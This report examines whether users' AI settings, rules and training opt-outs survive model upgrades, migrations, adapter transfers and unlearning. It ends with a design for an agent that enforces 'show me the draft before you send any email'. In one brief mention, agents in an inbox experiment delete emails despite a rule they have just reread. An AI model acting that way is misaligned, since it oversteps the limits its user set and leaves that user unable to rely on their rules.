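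They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. To check this method, they shuffled the answers between the old and new models 1,000 times, and it found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

There are three possible upgrades among the three models, including the direct step from GPT-5.4 to Sol. For each upgrade, every subject had some items that got reliably better and others that got reliably worse. The table shows the results for the instruction tasks.

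| Upgrade | Change in average score | Tasks reliably better | Tasks reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The step to GPT-5.5 raised the average, but 25 of the 300 instruction tasks got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, 40 tasks got worse and 20 got better. Results for another 23% of the tasks were inconclusive, so there may be smaller losses that the study could not confirm.

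Sol lost points mostly on exact compliance. The instruction tasks have a strict check and a loose one that ignores certain formatting differences. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict check but only 0.04 points below on the loose one. The number of answers that failed only the strict check rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000, while the number that failed both hardly changed.

This matters most for overrides about form, such as a ban on em dashes or a six-word limit, which a nearly correct answer still breaks. It is weaker evidence about a rule such as "Show me the draft before you send any email", because the test items require text responses and don't measure whether an agent still waits for approval before it acts.

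The percentages probably overstate how much a typical instruction would change. Xu and Wu selected tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because tests with the same result every time can't reveal a difference. They also studied only one company's models.

Testing a rule once before an upgrade and once after is a poor way to find out whether it still works. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per item at random from each model, only 87 of the 202 items that had become reliably worse went from right to wrong. Of the 175 items that did go from right to wrong, eight had become reliably better.

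The wording of instructions also affects how well they work after the model is replaced. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of judgements regressed with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The study suggests that a structured rubric can limit regressions, because the new model can follow explicit rules even where its unguided judgement has changed. Going back to an older model can also cause more regressions than a successful upgrade did, so users who have adapted their instructions to the new model can't assume that returning to the old one is safe.

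#### Ten overrides

Suppose Priya has given her assistant ten rules, and each has a 13.3% chance of getting reliably worse and a 6.7% chance of improving when the model changes. If the outcomes for the ten rules are independent, the probability that none gets worse is (1 − 0.133)¹⁰, or about 24%, so the probability that at least one gets worse is about 76%. The probability that at least one improves is about 50%.

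The 76% only illustrates how modest risks add up. The 13.3% comes from a single upgrade and from tasks that the models found difficult, and Priya's rules may be easier. The ten chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that gets worse at formatting will probably follow several formatting rules less reliably. In the extreme case, where either all ten rules get worse or none does, the probability that any get worse is 13.3%. A rule that gets worse may also still work most of the time, since a fall from 95% to 70% would count.

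### Apps that change the model underneath

Many people use a language model through an app whose developer pays OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access. When the provider retires a model, requests to it fail, and the developer has to switch to another one. The user's instructions then go to a model that the user hasn't tried them on, and in many cases the developer hasn't either.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how developers handle these forced migrations by searching GitHub for code changes that replaced a retired model. Kim found 3,933 changes connected with models that providers had already shut down and, after correcting for false matches, estimates that developers made 82% of the real migrations after the shutdown date. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late migrations were repairs and 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure.

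The length of notice made a large difference. Developers were late in 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models, for which they had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of migrations away from OpenAI's Assistants API, for which they had a year's notice. The comparison isn't perfect, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Experience did not seem to help. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, developers were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones.

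In about 93% of the migrations, developers simply replaced the old model's name with the new one. Only 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a *regression suite*, a set of tests that checks whether what used to work still does. About 11% of the code changes added a line that tests or evaluates something. Some developers will have run existing tests or tried the new model by hand without mentioning it, so these figures understate how many tested. They had good reason to test, because a new model can accept the same request and handle it differently.

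A failure can also look like an ordinary answer. In 8% of the real migrations, the app had been failing silently because its code caught the error and displayed something else. One app meant to identify breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A user of such an app might conclude that the model had started ignoring their instructions, when no model was producing the answers.

### Memory that another model wrote

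When a model is replaced, an agent's long-term memory usually stays, so the new model has to work from the old one's notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and the answers were random codes so that the models could not have learned them in training.

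Each model turned every history into two kinds of memory, free-text notes and records with a *fixed schema*. The model decided what to keep in the notes and how to phrase it. The researchers had set the structure of the records in advance, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, and the model only filled in the values. Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's.

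| Memory | Model answering | Correct with its own memory | Correct with the other model's memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 points |
| Free-text notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 points |

The fixed-schema records worked equally well whichever model had filled them in, but results with free-text notes depended mostly on which model had written them. Both models scored between 34% and 38% with Llama's notes and about 47% with Qwen's. In a preliminary test, Llama's notes had kept 64.5% of the necessary information and Qwen's had kept 85.6%.

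The loss of 13.28 points is the difference between Qwen's score on the inherited notes and the score it would have reached on notes of its own. Someone who switched from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes would see accuracy fall by less than four points, from 37.6% to 33.9%. The main problem was missing content, and accuracy did not recover when the researchers rewrote some of the notes in the new model's style.

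Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each with a threshold of five percentage points. Two of them failed. They had expected free-text notes to lose more than five points, averaged over both directions, when another model took over, and to lose over five points more than fixed-schema records. Instead, the notes did slightly better on average, because the gain in one direction outweighed the loss in the other.

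The other two predictions held. One concerned the embeddings that software uses to search a memory store. Recomputing every embedding with a newer version of the embedding model raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%, but recomputing only half raised it to 47.5%. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software compared old and new embeddings without reporting an error, even though their numbers had different meanings. After such a partial update, a user's rule could still be in the store but come up less often in searches.

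The last prediction was that inherited notes would be easier to repair with the original history. The target was 90% of the accuracy the new model reached with its own notes. Models with only the old notes missed the target for all 48 histories because they could not restore facts the notes had left out. With the original history, Qwen met the target for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama met it for none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

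Keeping the original conversations helps with repairs, but it also preserves whatever the user has asked the agent to forget. Fixed-schema records avoid some of this conflict, though they can hold only what their designer anticipated. Such a record would easily fit "Ask before sending email" but probably not "Go gently when you write to my sister."

The study has clear limits. Its two models are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, and they come from different companies, so the test resembles a change of provider more than an ordinary upgrade. The study also used a schema that suited the questions well, and the questions tested whether a model could find a fact, not whether it would obey an instruction.

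### A personal adapter on a new model

An adapter is harder to carry over than a note, because it isn't text that the new model can take as input. It adds a small correction, *BA*, to a table of the base model's weights, *W*. *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables trained on the user's data. Training fits the correction to one particular *W*, so the correction can have a different effect if an update changes *W*. If the new model has different layers, it may have no table of the right shape to add the correction to.

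*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to move an adapter to a new model on the user's own phone. It notes that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and that Apple's documentation ties each adapter to one version. A company can retrain its own adapters on a server, but it can't retrain a personal one there unless the user's private data leaves the phone.

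The main test used film tags. Each of 19 people had tagged between 92 and 251 films, and a personal adapter learned to predict which of 15 tags that person would choose. After a model upgrade, the phone can use a general adapter that the model's vendor trains on public examples, or it can retrain a personal adapter if it has kept the films and the user's tags.

Heirloom, the researchers' method, needs the films but not the tags:

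1. The old model, with the personal adapter, reads each stored film description and gives a probability for each of the 15 tags.
2. The phone saves these probabilities and unloads the old model, since many phones can't hold both models in memory.
3. The phone loads the new model with the vendor's adapter and trains that adapter until its probabilities are close to the saved ones.
4. The new personal adapter replaces the old one, and the phone deletes the saved probabilities.

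The old model's probabilities contain more information than its top tag alone. If it gives a film a 55% chance of "dark comedy" and a 40% chance of "violence", the new model learns that this user could plausibly have chosen either. Models trained on the full probabilities were 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than those trained on only the top tag.

The table gives the range of results across three upgrades, compared with the old personal model.

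| Adapter on the new model | What the phone must have kept | Change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's adapter | Nothing | −12.1 to −15.4 points | 38% to 47% |
| Retrained on the user's tags | Film descriptions and tags | +0.1 to +2.4 points | 15% to 21% |
| Heirloom with the user's films | Film descriptions | −0.3 to +1.9 points | 13% to 15% |
| Heirloom with public examples | Nothing | −0.5 to −1.9 points | 13% to 14% |

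The vendor's adapter returns the user to something close to a default. Heirloom recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and most of the gain came from the personal model's predictions. When the researchers used the old model without the user's adapter as the teacher, accuracy was 10.6 to 15 points below the old personal model's.

An old adapter can work poorly on a new model even when the two models have the same structure and differ only in their weights. Chen and colleagues copied the old adapter to an updated version of the model Qwen3-4B. It loaded without difficulty, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, 18 of the 19 people got worse results, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Similarly, a new version of a program may open an old settings file but interpret it differently. Heirloom lost only 0.8 points on the same update.

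Even where average accuracy fully recovered, about one in seven previously correct answers became wrong. That may be acceptable for film tags, but it would be far less so if the adapter had learned to show the user a draft before sending an email, because each new error could be an email sent without the user seeing it. Film tags are also a simpler kind of preference than most opt-outs, so the study doesn't show how well a learned refusal would transfer.

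Heirloom copies the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers, whereas retraining on the user's own tags corrects more of those mistakes. Heirloom also carries over what the adapter learned from tags the phone no longer stores. That is the method's purpose, but a user who deleted the tags to erase what the phone had learned from them would not want it.

The results depend on how much data the phone has kept. In a second test, the adapter predicted how 100 people would rate products. When trained on only 128 reviews per person, Heirloom ended 0.9 points below the old personal model, and accuracy was lower than before the upgrade for 67 of the 100 people. With all 450 available reviews per person, it ended 0.7 points above the old model.

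For a user with 83 stored films, a transfer to the larger Qwen model on a OnePlus 15 phone took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining with the user's tags took about 10 minutes and used 5%. If the phone kept no films and used public examples instead, the transfer would take about two hours and use 60%. Those times are practical for a phone that charges overnight, although the researchers timed the runs with the screen off and an external fan on the phone.

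The phone also has to keep the old model until the transfer's first step is complete. If an update deletes that model sooner, the phone can't recover the user's preferences from the adapter alone. It then has to retrain from the user's tags, if it still has them, or start again with the vendor's adapter.

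## Opting out of training, and behaviour that returns after retraining

Companies train new models partly on people's conversations with earlier ones. If a user opts out, the company has to keep their conversations out of future training data, but the opt-out doesn't change models it has already trained. To remove something from a trained model, the company has to alter the model itself, and later training can bring the removed content back.

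### What the opt-outs cover

OpenAI says ChatGPT's opt-out applies to new conversations. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 review of the setting, found nothing on OpenAI's help pages that extends the opt-out to earlier ones.

The setting applies to the whole account, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate control for voice mode and another for the programming environments people use with Codex. OpenAI may also use what people write in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, to improve its models even if they have opted out. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter the exception for feedback. If someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

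Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that when a Claude user turns off the model improvement setting, the company stops using both new and stored chats in future training runs. The chats stay in runs that have already started and in finished models. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag, for example to train models that detect harmful content. It treats feedback much as OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that after a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it.

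Until 2025, Anthropic trained on people's chats only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change to training by default. Anthropic asked existing users to choose, and after 8 October 2025 they could not keep using Claude until they did. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if they don't.

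Google's setting for its Gemini assistant is called "Keep Activity", formerly "Gemini Apps Activity". TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a notice saying that turning it off would stop human review "for future chats". Google stores chats for 72 hours even when the setting is off, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*. The setting also doesn't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services, or from using human reviewers to protect users and the public (Google, 2026).

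In 2025, Meta began training its AI on the public posts of adults in the EU and on their questions to its AI assistant. It relied on legitimate interests instead of consent as its legal basis, so people who didn't want this had to submit an objection.

### Three weeks with the setting on

Suppose Marek opens an account on 1 March and opts out of training the same day. On 1 June the training setting turns back on without his knowledge, as some ChatGPT users reported in 2026. He notices on 22 June and turns it off again. The company starts training runs on 15 June and 1 September, each using only conversations from before its start date. The table shows which runs could include his conversations under the two companies' published rules.

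| Marek's conversations | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March to May, setting off | Neither run | Neither run |
| Begun in April, continued on 5 June | Unclear | June run, possibly including the part from April |
| 1 to 14 June, setting on | Both runs | June run |
| 15 to 21 June, setting on | September run | Neither run |
| From 22 June, setting off | Neither run | Neither run |
| Any conversation in which he rated an answer | Any later run | Any later run |

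Under OpenAI's rules, Marek's second opt-out protects only new conversations, so the company could still use everything from the three weeks in September. Anthropic would leave those conversations out of the September run but not out of the June run, which had already started.

The April conversation is a problem because Anthropic's rules apply to "new or resumed" chats, and Anthropic may use the entire conversation. If Marek adds one question in June, what he wrote in April, when he had opted out, could become available for training.

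The entry for March to May assumes that the company follows the setting in force at the time of each conversation. That is the natural reading of both companies' promises, but it requires recording the setting for every conversation. If the software checked only the account's current setting, which was on when the June run began, it could include everything since March.

Marek can reduce the damage by deleting the June conversations. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* not to train future models on deleted chats. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI schedules deleted chats for removal within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the user's identity. Deletion may not help with Gemini if someone has already reviewed the chat. Google (2025) stated that it kept reviewed chats separate from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity.

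Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude would have protected Marek better. Neither company uses them to improve its models, even when the account's training setting is on, so a silent reset of that setting doesn't affect them. But if he saved a temporary chat, it would become an ordinary one and follow the account's setting.

### A signal for websites

Website owners can state their preferences in robots.txt, a file with instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a shared signal in this file about using a site's content to train generative AI. Owners previously had to write separate rules for each company's crawler. Support for the signal is voluntary, and OpenAI planned to implement it "in the coming months".

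The website stores this preference, and crawlers normally read the file again when they return, so the refusal is repeated much as it is with Global Privacy Control. ChatGPT's training switch has no such backup for a signed-in user, because the setting is stored in the OpenAI account and nothing on Marek's phone repeats his refusal.

The signal shares a weakness with the switch, since OpenAI didn't promise in its announcement to discard pages collected before the owner added the signal. It also gives no direct control to people who post on someone else's site, because the site's owner decides what the file contains.

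### Removing what a model has learned

Models can memorise details such as email addresses and phone numbers, although a conversation in the training data doesn't necessarily leave anything in the model that a stranger could retrieve. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce the personal information in the data before training. The surest way to remove memorised details is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

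*Unlearning* is the cheaper alternative. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The standard description, given by Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, begins with a model *M*₀ trained on a dataset *D*. The company wants to remove the effect of *F*, the part of *D* that the model should forget. It may also choose a set *R* from the rest of the data, to preserve the model's other abilities. An unlearning method *U* then produces a new model:

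*M*₁ = *U*(*M*₀, *F*, *R*)

Unlearning succeeds if *M*₁ behaves much like a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*.

Many methods do this with further training. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, express the aim as finding the weights that maximise

forgetting − *γ* × change

"Forgetting" rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the text in *F*. "Change" measures how much its output on *R* differs from the original model's. *γ* sets the weight of the penalty for this difference, without which a method could score well by ruining the model.

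The company may later *fine-tune* *M*₁, or train it further on a smaller dataset, *B*. If the resulting model, *M*₂, produces some of the removed content again, researchers call this *relearning*. To test for it, they check whether *M*₂ can reproduce *T*, a chosen part of *F*. Relearning is *benign* when *B* is harmless data that has nothing in common with *T* (*B* ∩ *T* = ∅). A model that had never seen *T* couldn't learn it from such data, so benign relearning shows that the unlearning method had suppressed the content without fully removing it.

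### Why harmless training brings content back

McKinney and colleagues compared three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Each method reduced the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64% to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, and nearly all the knowledge returned. For two of the methods, training on Wikipedia text restored the original score. The third method, which was their own, resisted training on Wikipedia better than the other two, but not training on harmless biology papers.

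It seems natural that text on a related topic would revive removed knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure matters more. They used a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born.
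- **Same structure:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

In one comparison, training on the questions about different authors restored the missing names after only a few steps, while training on the questions about the same authors never did, even after many. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text brought back about as much removed content as passages about Harry Potter did.

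According to the researchers, this happened because unlearning suppressed the opening phrase of the model's old answers more strongly than the names that followed it. The answers had all begun with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is". When fine-tuning restored the phrase, the names came back with it.

The remedy was to paraphrase the questions before unlearning, so that the model couldn't satisfy the training by suppressing one sentence pattern. After 50 unlearning steps with the varied questions, the names no longer returned. The model also retained more information about the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16.

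Yoon and colleagues also found that removed content returned faster when they trained only an adapter than when they trained all the weights. An adapter trained on one user's data could therefore bring back something the company had removed from the base model, although the study didn't test such adapters.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that a model can stop producing something long before it loses the underlying knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in the input. That ability declined only after far more training. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a model trained on two languages and then trained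 further on only one.

#### When suppression survives

Unrelated training doesn't always restore what a company has removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny model with about 800,000 weights to complete a secret sentence, then edited it to suppress the secret. When they fine-tuned it for 50 steps on background text that didn't contain the secret, the probability that the model would produce the secret stayed below 0.3%. They counted 90% as recovery.

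Edited models produced the secret again after one to three steps of training on it. A classifier trained to recognise memorised text from a model's internal activity also still worked after suppression. So someone with access to the model's weights could detect a trace of the secret, even though the model no longer produced it in ordinary use.

These findings are compatible with the Wikipedia result, because the models, the removed content and the methods all differed. To know whether a removal has survived an update, a company has to test the updated model. If it asks only the questions it used for unlearning, it may miss content that differently worded questions would bring out.

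### Re-applying a removal after each update

A company can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after fine-tuning:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

McKinney and colleagues found that this restored part of the suppression, even in models fine-tuned on the hazardous text itself. It worked better with their method than with the other two. The calculation takes little compute because the company doesn't have to repeat the unlearning, and the saved change is a kind of removal marker for the model.

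The company has to control the weights to do this. It can re-apply the change when it updates its own model or fine-tunes one for a customer, but it can't make someone who has downloaded the model do the same. The formula also requires models whose weights match one for one, so a company that moves to a model with a different structure can't add the old change. It would have to unlearn the content again or keep the data out of the new model's training.

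### Training a removal to last

Another approach prepares the model for later updates before the company releases it. The risk is that a model can resist relearning simply because it has become worse at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, designed a method to avoid this:

1. They copy the unlearned model, train the copy on the removed answers and record how its weights change.
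2. They apply the recorded change to the model they want to protect and to a reference copy of the unlearned model.
3. They train the protected model to keep suppressing the removed answers after the change, while matching the updated reference copy on everything else.
4. They repeat the process, test how well the resulting versions learn a new task, and use those results to choose one for release.

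The method depends on updating the reference copy. If the protected model had to match a copy from before the change, the training would penalise it for useful learning as well as for damage.

The table shows the results of fine-tuning three versions of a three-billion-weight model to sort news articles by topic. The recovery score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model's answers match the removed ones.

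| Protection against relearning | News accuracy after fine-tuning | Recovery score before | Recovery score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| Matched to the old reference | 78.9% | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Matched to the updated reference | 85.2% | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The version matched to the old reference recovered the least but also learned the news task worst. The version matched to the updated reference learned the task better than the unprotected version and still recovered very little. The original model, before any unlearning, reached 86.7%, so the removal lowered the score slightly.

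News sorting was a mild test. In another test, on removed facts about real people, harmless fine-tuning raised an unprotected model's accuracy from zero to 33%, while a protected model's accuracy reached 10%.

The protection is weaker against deliberate attempts to recover the content. With one unlearning method, the researchers retrained the model on a tenth of the removed answers and measured how much of the rest came back. The recovery score reached 88 without the protection and 52 with it. Each unlearned model also needs its own round of preparation, which adds work if users keep sending deletion requests.

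### Why shared weights rarely hold one person's override

These experiments concern removed knowledge, such as authors' names and facts about biology, in models with at most about eight billion weights. They don't test whether a model keeps respecting one user's refusal, such as a refusal to let it send emails without approval. That learned behaviour might fade in the same way, but the results can't show how often this would happen in a leading assistant.

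Companies have good reasons not to store such a refusal in the weights that all users share. If a company trained the shared model to hold Marek's emails for approval, the model might hold everyone else's too, unless it also learned to recognise Marek. If he changed his mind, the company would have to retrain the model. A personal adapter keeps his preference separate from other people's, but it may not work on the next base model.

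For these reasons, an assistant usually keeps a personal override outside the model, as a setting, a permission rule or a line of text. Retraining doesn't delete that record, though the model may follow a line of text less reliably afterwards.

The company also has to store an opt-out from training outside the model and apply it again whenever it assembles data for a new run. A mistake at that stage is unusually hard to repair. When an update turns on an unwanted button, the user can turn it off again and lose little. But if Marek's three weeks of conversations enter the June run, turning the setting off doesn't remove them from the finished model, and unlearning may only suppress them until the next update. A company that discovers that opt-outs have been reset should therefore identify the affected conversations and exclude them before the next run begins, even if the users' settings now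 display "on".

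## Designs that keep an override in force

In February 2026, Mozilla added an AI Controls page to Firefox's settings. Its "Block AI enhancements" switch turns off the browser's generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the switch also stops pop-ups that promote these features, and users' choices "stay in place across updates". Firefox shows that a company can build an opt-out that lasts, but an AI agent needs more than a switch because its users state rules in their own words.

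### Firefox's AI controls

Users can also set each feature to one of three states. "Available" means they can see the feature and try it, "Enabled" means they have opted in, and "Blocked" means the feature is hidden and doesn't work. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a post on Mozilla's forum, the product manager stef explained that nothing runs or downloads while a feature is only available. Blocking a feature deletes any AI model it has downloaded to the computer.

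Mozilla's browser code stores the main switch separately from each feature's setting. A feature still set to "default" follows the main switch, so a new feature starts out blocked for anyone who has used that switch to block all of them. The launch version covered five features, including page translation and a sidebar chatbot. Mozilla's *AIControls*, a guide for administrators, now also lists speech recognition, AI-generated widgets and Smart Window, an assistant that works with the user's open tabs. If the code works as intended, people who turned on the block in February never saw these additions.

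Someone who blocks everything can still make an exception. Several people on the forum wanted the individual controls to disappear once the main switch was on, but stef replied that a person might want to block AI in general but keep translations. Another user in the discussion had done that.

The design has some weaknesses. When a user lifts the general block, the code makes every feature available again unless the user has enabled it. Someone who had blocked only the chatbot, then turned the general block on and off again, would lose the original block. Firefox also asks for confirmation when people turn the general block on, but not when they turn it off. One forum user called the confirmation screen a "scare screen" and a dark pattern. The screen does tell people which features they will lose, but a warning would be more useful when they turn the block off, since some of the features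 can send data to outside companies.

According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the block doesn't cover websites, search engines, or older machine learning that ranks or classifies content. Extensions lose access to the AI that Firefox supplies, but they can still use outside AI services.

### What the low usage figures show

Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch, and 3% turned off specific features. People were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI than features such as translation.

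These figures should reassure companies that fear a mass exit, since few people used Mozilla's switch even though it was prominent and broad in scope. The figures are much weaker evidence that the other users want AI in their browser. Most people leave most settings alone, and someone who ignores a feature has little reason to block it. Some of the strongest opponents may also have left before anyone could count them, since several people on the forum said they were moving to another browser.

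Firefox reports changes to the switch through its telemetry, which users can turn off. If the percentages come from telemetry, they leave out people who turned off both AI and telemetry. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

Even 1% of a large browser's users is a lot of people, and the switch costs the others almost nothing.

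### A narrower switch in Edge

The switch that Microsoft was testing in its Edge browser in October 2026 covers much less. Brink writes in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge* that it controls AI models that run on the user's own computer, and lists "off" as the default. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) describes how websites can use such models through Edge for tasks such as writing help. The setting carries a warning that some features might not work without the models, but Vivek pointed out that it was unclear which ones.

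The switch should help people short of storage, because these models can take up several gigabytes. Previously, they needed a policy setting meant for administrators and advanced users to prevent the download, according to Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome*. The switch is less useful for privacy, because a model on the computer can work without sending text to a server, and the switch's name doesn't suggest that it also turns off the Copilot features that run on Microsoft's servers.

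Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet* reported that in April the controls for Edge's other AI features were spread over several settings pages, with no single switch for all of them. The next month, Microsoft retired the browser's separate Copilot Mode and built its features into ordinary browsing. Jungco's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* (2026) reported that users could choose which of these features to use. However, they could no longer avoid them all by staying out of Copilot Mode.

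### A design for agents

Suppose Ines tells her agent, "Show me the draft before you send any email." To keep that rule in force, the agent's software needs a record of it, a check before each email, a reminder for the model, a test before the model changes, and a notice if the rule can't be carried over. Current products already have some of these parts.

#### A record outside the model

The software stores the rule as a structured entry that the model can read but can't change.

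| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ines's words | "Show me the draft before you send any email" |
| Covers | New emails, replies and forwards from all her accounts |
| Doesn't cover | Calendar invitations |
| Condition | Ines has approved the exact text |
| Set on | 3 March 2026 |
| Ends | When Ines changes it |
| Enforced by | A check on every tool that can send email |

A language model can fill in most of the fields. The constraint extractor that Wang and colleagues built already finds most lasting instructions, though it may miss one whose duration is unclear. If the model misreads an instruction, for example by assuming that the rule ends with the current task, the software will reliably enforce the mistake. The software should therefore show Ines the entry once and let her correct it. The entry also needs a link to the message it came from, so that deleting the message doesn't silently delete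 the rule.

Claude Code keeps part of such a record. According to Anthropic, its permissions screen lists every rule and the file that contains it. The rules have no field for the user's own wording or an end date.

#### A check before the action

Before the email tool runs, ordinary code looks up the record and holds the message if Ines has not approved it. Claude Code's permission rules work this way. Anthropic describes them as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A rule can deny an action, make the software ask first, or allow it. Programmers can also add a *hook*, their own code that runs before each tool call and can block it. Anthropic says the rules that deny or ask still apply even if the hook approves the call.

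Two agents can apply the same rules differently. Suppose Ines allowed the email tool and later added a rule to ask before using it. Claude Code checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so it would ask her. Docker's agent software checks "allow" rules first, so it would send the email without asking. Exporting both rules from Claude Code to Docker's software would therefore lose her override, even if they were copied exactly.

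Anthropic's Claude assistant can also ask for approval when it drafts or sends email from a user's Gmail account. Tools that write or delete are set to "Needs approval" by default, and tools that only read are always allowed, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. In August 2026, 9to5Google quoted a support page on which Anthropic promised that Claude asks before sending "by default". Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* now limits that promise to use "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check decides whether to involve the user, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

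Users who want to approve every email can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask". Those who were happy with the default in August had no reason to do either, so they have no recorded override to protect them in Auto mode. Administrators who relied on Windows' old backup default had no recorded override either.

The check still covers only the routes listed in it. For example, a University of Vermont guide notes that Claude Code can reach the same file through its file tools or a command. Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network however a command is written.

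For email, the safest place for the check would be the mail account itself, because every way of sending goes through it. Gmail makes this difficult because one permission, gmail.compose, covers both managing drafts and sending messages, according to Composio's *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?*. If Ines gives the agent read-only access instead, the connection doesn't let the agent send email. It can still write drafts in the chat, but she has to copy and send them herself, which is less convenient.

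#### A reminder after each summary

After compaction, the software puts the rule back into the context window. The check would stop an unapproved email anyway, but with the rule in context, the model will present a draft instead of repeatedly trying to send the email and being blocked. For preferences that code can't enforce, this reminder is the main protection.

When Claude Code summarises a conversation, it reloads most of the content it read at the start of the session, but it summarises rules that apply only to certain files along with the conversation. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must survive into the project's main instruction file. Agents may still break a rule they have just reread, as some did in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment when they deleted emails.

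#### A test before a new model goes live

Before replacing the model, the provider can test the new one on tasks where Ines's rule applies, using an email tool that records messages without sending them. The provider counts how often the new model presents a draft first and compares the result with the old model's. The test should also include tasks the rule doesn't cover, such as finding an old email, because a model that asks for approval at every step is also misapplying the rule.

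How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of tests. If a model breaks the rule with probability *p* each time, it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 6% of the time would pass all 50 tests about 5% of the time. To have the same chance of catching a model that fails 1% of the time, the provider would need about 300 tests. Even then, the tests may be easier than Ines's real work, where the rule could be 100,000 tokens away.

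Testing an individual user's rules when a model is replaced is the part of the design furthest from current practice. Kim found that few developers mention any evaluation when they replace a retired model. If a rule fails the test, the provider can try a clearer wording, keep the old model for that user for a while, or tell the user what no longer works.

#### A notice and a log

When the software can't carry a rule over, it should quote the rule and explain why it can't be carried over and what will happen until the user responds. It should also log who or what made each change. Such a log would have helped settle the complaints about ChatGPT's training switch.

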